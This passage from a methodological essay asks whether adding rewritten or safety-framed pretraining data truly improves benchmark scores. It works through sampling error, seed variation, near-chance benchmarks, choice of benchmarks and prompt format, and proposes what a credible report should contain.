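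Researchers could run a stronger test by predicting the results before training. They could apply one harm classifier to a raw crawl, to C4 and to an educational corpus, remove the same share of pages from each, and compare the removed pages with the rest on several quality scores. They would then train arms A, B, C and F on each corpus. If poor text is the explanation, C − B should be positive only where the removed pages are worse than average, and C should score about the same as F on all three corpora.

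## Checking whether the result survives other evaluation choices

Before using control arms to explain a gain in benchmark score, evaluators need to establish that the gain exists. Maini and colleagues measured a 0.7-point gain after adding rewritten pages, using one training run per arm, nine benchmarks and one way of asking the questions. Changing any of these could change the size of T and possibly its sign. Several of the checks need only the published scores and some arithmetic.

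### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and another set of the same size would give a slightly different score. Suppose two models answer shares p₁ and p₂ of n questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

The table gives this formula's results for the raw-data model and the model with rewritten pages, assuming the usual public test sets, with their sizes rounded.

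| Benchmark | Questions | Score from guessing | Change with rewritten pages | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 1,300 | 50% | +3.7 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,200 | 20% | +2.1 | 1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,200 | 25% | +1.8 | 2.1 |
| MMLU | 14,000 | 25% | +1.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,300 | 0% | +0.7 | 1.0 |
| ARC Easy | 2,400 | 25% | +0.6 | 1.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 25% | −0.4 | 3.1 |
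| PIQA | 1,800 | 50% | −1.3 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 18,000 | 0% | −2.2 | 0.5 |
| Average of nine | | | +0.7 | 0.56 |

The standard error of the average is the square root of the sum of the nine squared standard errors, divided by nine. This gives a 95 percent interval for the gain of −0.4 to +1.8 points, so the result is compatible with a small loss. OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science with only 500 questions, contributes more than a third of the variance.

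The best-supported change in the table is the fall on TriviaQA, which is more than four times its standard error. The rise on Winogrande is about 1.9 times its standard error. Even if the two models were equally able, there would be about a 40 percent chance of a difference at least that large on one or more of the nine benchmarks.

The formula overstates the error somewhat, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. A paired comparison uses this fact. If b is the share of questions that only the curated model answers correctly, and c the share that only the comparison model does, then

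SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

A gain of 3.7 points on Winogrande means about 47 more correct answers. If the models disagreed on a quarter of the questions, with the curated model right on 182 of them and the raw-data model right on 135, the standard error would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 points, and the gain would look much less like luck. If the two models' right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.5 on every benchmark, the standard error of the nine-benchmark average would fall from 0.56 to 0.40 points. The actual standard errors depend on the models' answers to individual questions, which can't be recovered from a table of percentages.

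### Variation between training runs

Comparing models on the same questions accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for chance in training. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of repeated pretraining runs, trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each and concluded that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, "with some exceptions". A team with only one run per arm can't tell whether one of its runs is such an exception.

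In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora, using three seeds for each combination, and measured how much results varied between seeds. For their largest models, which had a billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points on most benchmarks for some corpora. That is an upper figure, and the larger models of Maini and colleagues may vary less.

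The next table estimates intervals for how much the 0.7-point gain could vary with the random seed. It treats seed effects as independent across benchmarks. If a seed that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on others, the intervals should be wider.

| Errors counted | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions, independent errors | 0.56 | −0.4 to +1.8 |
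| Choice of questions, paired (correlation 0.5) | 0.40 | −0.1 to +1.5 |
| Paired, plus seed variation of 1 point per benchmark | 0.62 | −0.5 to +1.9 |
| Paired, plus seed variation of 2 points per benchmark | 1.02 | −1.3 to +2.7 |

The last two rows count some random variation twice, because the two models' seeds cause part of their disagreement on individual questions. Every interval includes zero, so one run per arm isn't enough to establish the gain, though it may well be real.

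Scores also vary within a single training run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested billion-parameter models at each of the last 30 checkpoints, the copies saved during training, and found that ARC-Challenge scores varied over a range of 1.7 points. Rewritten pages raised the ARC-Challenge score by 1.8 points, so stopping the run slightly earlier or later might have removed most of that gain.

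A team that can't afford repeated training runs can find out which benchmarks are noisy by checking how much their scores vary between the final checkpoints of one run. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting point and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between a single run's final checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). The team can also average the scores of several late checkpoints to reduce noise, though this won't correct for an unlucky starting point.

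Error bars on a safety graph don't necessarily show how much results would vary between training runs. Sam and colleagues report attack success rates with standard deviations over five seeds, but their appendix describes averaging over five samples of the models' output. These seeds appear to control only how a finished model picks its words.

A gain in a small model may also disappear in a larger one. Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two corpora would be better for a billion-parameter model, and they were right for about 80 percent of pairs. Many of those pairs must have been easy to rank, because the 25 corpora range from C4 to heavily filtered educational text. The success rate is presumably lower for two corpora whose scores differ by less than a point.

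### Benchmarks near chance

Both CommonsenseQA scores are within about a point of random guessing, and both MMLU scores are less than 4 points above chance. These two benchmarks account for 3.4 of the 6.3 points gained in total across the nine benchmarks. Without them, the average gain is 0.4 points.

The CommonsenseQA result is almost no evidence of common sense. A model that can't follow the answer format may choose the same letter nearly every time, and its score then depends on how often that letter is correct. Training on different text could change the preferred letter without changing the model's underlying ability. The MMLU gain is harder to dismiss because both scores are above chance and the gain is more than twice its standard error. But a change in preferred letter could also affect the MMLU score if some letters are correct more often than others.

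These scores may understate the models' abilities. Magnusson and colleagues used a "cloze" format, in which the model assigns a probability to the full text of each answer instead of picking a letter. With this format, nine of their ten benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA and MMLU, were informative for models of up to a billion parameters. They should be at least as informative for the 1.7-billion-parameter safety models.

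Heineman and colleagues tested a related metric, bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length. They judged each benchmark by its signal-to-noise ratio, the spread of scores among models trained on different corpora divided by the variation between late checkpoints.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct predictions, usual score | Correct predictions, bits per byte |
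|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |

The predictions are about which of two corpora gives the better billion-parameter model, based on results from models with 150 million parameters. With the usual score, predictions from GSM8K were no better than chance. The 0.7-point change on GSM8K after rewriting therefore deserves very little weight, and so does the later 3-point drop when Maini and colleagues added refusals and moral lessons.

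Bits per byte may improve even if a model gets no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with a subject may assign more probability to all the plausible answers, right and wrong. Safety data that includes pages rewritten as school lessons could have this effect on a science quiz, so a team should also report the difference in probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one.

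### Which benchmarks enter the average

Winogrande accounts for 3.7 of the 6.3 points gained from rewritten pages when the benchmarks are summed. Without it, the average gain falls from 0.7 to 0.3 points. Leaving out any other single benchmark gives an average gain of between 0.5 and 1.1 points, so the gain stays positive whichever benchmark is left out.

Leaving out more benchmarks gives a researcher much more freedom to change the result. There are 84 ways to choose six of the nine benchmarks, and the average change ranges from −0.2 to +1.7 points. A team that picked its six after seeing the scores could more than double its reported gain. Only five of the 84 choices give a loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but all 84 averages come from the same two training runs, so they are far from independent.

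The result also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Averaging the benchmark scores gives 500 OpenBookQA questions the same influence as 18,000 TriviaQA questions. If every question counted equally, the loss on TriviaQA would outweigh all the gains, and the average would fall by about 0.3 points. Neither weighting is obviously right, since nobody needs a model to be good at these nine tests in particular, but researchers should choose one before they see the results.

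The model also trained on refusals and moral lessons scored on average only 0.1 points higher than the model trained on raw data, and 0.3 points lower when Winogrande is excluded. This comparison matters more for claims of a negative alignment tax, because that model was much safer than the one trained with rewritten pages alone.

The 2026 experiment on timing is close to a replication. Both papers include a model trained only on the safest pages and one trained with rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons from the start. The table shows how the second model's score differed from the first's on the seven benchmarks that both papers used.

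| Benchmark | Maini and colleagues (2025) | Sam and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| GSM8K | −1.0 | +2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| PIQA | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| TriviaQA | −1.3 | +6.7 |
| Winogrande | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| Average of seven | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Average without TriviaQA | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Four of the seven benchmarks moved in opposite directions in the two papers, and only PIQA rose in both. Winogrande is one of the four, so its large contribution to the 2025 gain looks more like luck.

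Without TriviaQA, the two averages nearly agree, so a true gain of 0.2 or 0.3 points over safe pages alone is plausible. But each average has a sampling error of around 0.8 points before pairing, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### How the questions are put

Sampling error can't explain the disagreement over TriviaQA. The 6.7-point gain in the 2026 paper is more than 20 times its standard error, and the 1.3-point loss in the 2025 paper is 2.6 times its standard error. Seed variation of 2 points wouldn't explain the 8-point gap either.

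The more likely cause is the lack of worked examples in the later paper's TriviaQA prompts, which would also explain why its scores are so much lower overall. The scoring adds to the problem because it counts a written answer as correct only if it matches an accepted one, so a long sentence containing the right answer can get no credit.

The GSM8K scores fit this explanation. GSM8K was the only benchmark on which Sam and colleagues gave worked examples, and the two papers roughly agree on it. The model trained only on safe pages scored 5.7 percent in the earlier paper and 4.9 percent in the later one. This is only indirect support, because scores this low can't differ by much.

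If the gain disappeared when the models were given examples, the safety data would probably have taught them only to answer briefly. That skill has some value in a base model, but post-training teaches it anyway. Bits per byte is another check, because the model doesn't have to write out an answer. Using it also improved predictions about larger models more for TriviaQA than for MMLU, so TriviaQA is worth keeping.

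Changing the format can also reveal differences that multiple-choice questions miss. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann et al., 2026) trained Swedish models on text from three machine translation systems. Human raters had found clear differences in quality between the translations, yet the models got nearly the same scores on standard benchmarks, most of which are multiple-choice. When a language model judged the fluency of the models' sentence continuations, the models trained on better translations did better. Safety rewriting could similarly make a model's prose more stilted or preachy without lowering its ARC-Challenge score.

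### Corpora that resemble the benchmarks

A gain can survive all these checks and still arise because the training text resembles the tests. A typical quality filter favours web pages that resemble a reference collection, so a model trained on those pages should predict the reference text better. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), from researchers at Apple, reports that benchmark scores can rise even when the model doesn't predict that text any better.

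Its explanation is that the filter also favours part of the reference collection. The classifier selects whatever is least like an ordinary web page, so the resulting corpus matches that part of the collection better than the rest. This may raise benchmark scores, but a higher score is then weak evidence that the model has become better at good text in general. A harm filter that favours lesson-like pages could raise scores in the same way.

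Idahl and colleagues studied resemblance to benchmarks more directly. They translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages, then trained 2-billion-parameter models on either translated or native text. Averaged over five languages, the models trained on translations scored about 15 percent higher after 100 billion tokens. They needed 72 percent fewer tokens to match the native-text models' final score.

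To look for a reason, the team converted documents and benchmark questions into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. Questions from most of the benchmarks had more translated than native documents among their nearest neighbours, so the translated corpus may cover the subjects and style of the benchmarks better. Copied test questions don't explain the gain, because it remained after the team removed overlapping passages from the source text.

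The advantage reversed on some tests written for Norwegian speakers. Models trained on native text did better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and at answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster. On Norwegian versions of CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, the models trained on translations scored higher at later checkpoints. Both benchmarks also appear in the safety pretraining tables.

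The embedding comparison doesn't prove that resemblance caused the gain, and Idahl and colleagues trained each model only once. They also point out that the English source text was better filtered than the native text, which could explain the whole difference. Still, the experiment shows that the choice between two corpora can depend on whether the benchmarks share the origin and style of one of them.

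A team could run the same embedding test on safety data with little compute, counting how often the nearest neighbours of each benchmark question are original harmful pages, neutral rewrites or safety-framed rewrites, using equal numbers of each. If rewritten pages are much closer to the questions than the originals, and scores rise most on the benchmarks where they are closest, resemblance to the questions is a likely cause of the gains. It would also help to test models on other kinds of text, such as passages from novels or informal conversation. Harm filters tend to remove both, and none of the nine benchmarks uses them.

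Tuning a corpus on benchmarks can also make safety data look worse than it is. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that this inflated its own positive tax. A fair comparison should therefore include benchmarks that nobody used to design either the original corpus or the safety data.

### What a credible report would contain

The team should choose its benchmarks, prompts and weights before training the models, and publish the choice. It should also decide in advance which model to compare against and how large a difference would matter. Public models from earlier experiments can guide the selection. Heineman and colleagues found, for example, that 16 of MMLU's subjects separated corpora more reliably than the full test. Using other teams' models to choose those subjects is good design, but a team that chose them from its own results could create an apparent gain through the selection alone.

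The number of seeds should depend on the gain the team hopes to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.7 points on a fixed set of nine benchmarks, the standard error has to be about 0.25 points. If scores vary independently across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point per benchmark, that takes four runs per arm. If the standard deviation is 2 points, it takes fifteen. One run in the experiment by Sam and colleagues used about 5,000 processor-hours, so even four runs in each of two arms would take roughly 40,000. A team without that much compute could use shorter runs, or claim only what is consistent with its confidence interval.

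The interval should be for T itself and include both paired sampling error and seed variation. Separate error bars on two averages make it hard to work out the error of their difference. The change in attack success rate needs the same kind of interval and should be measured on the same runs as the benchmark scores, because a safety gain in one model and a capability gain in another don't show a negative tax.

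Finally, the report should list every run's score on every benchmark, including any the team left out of the average, next to the score from guessing. Releasing the answers to individual questions adds almost nothing to the cost, and it lets other researchers do the paired comparison and check whether the sign of T changes when they drop a benchmark or weight the questions differently.
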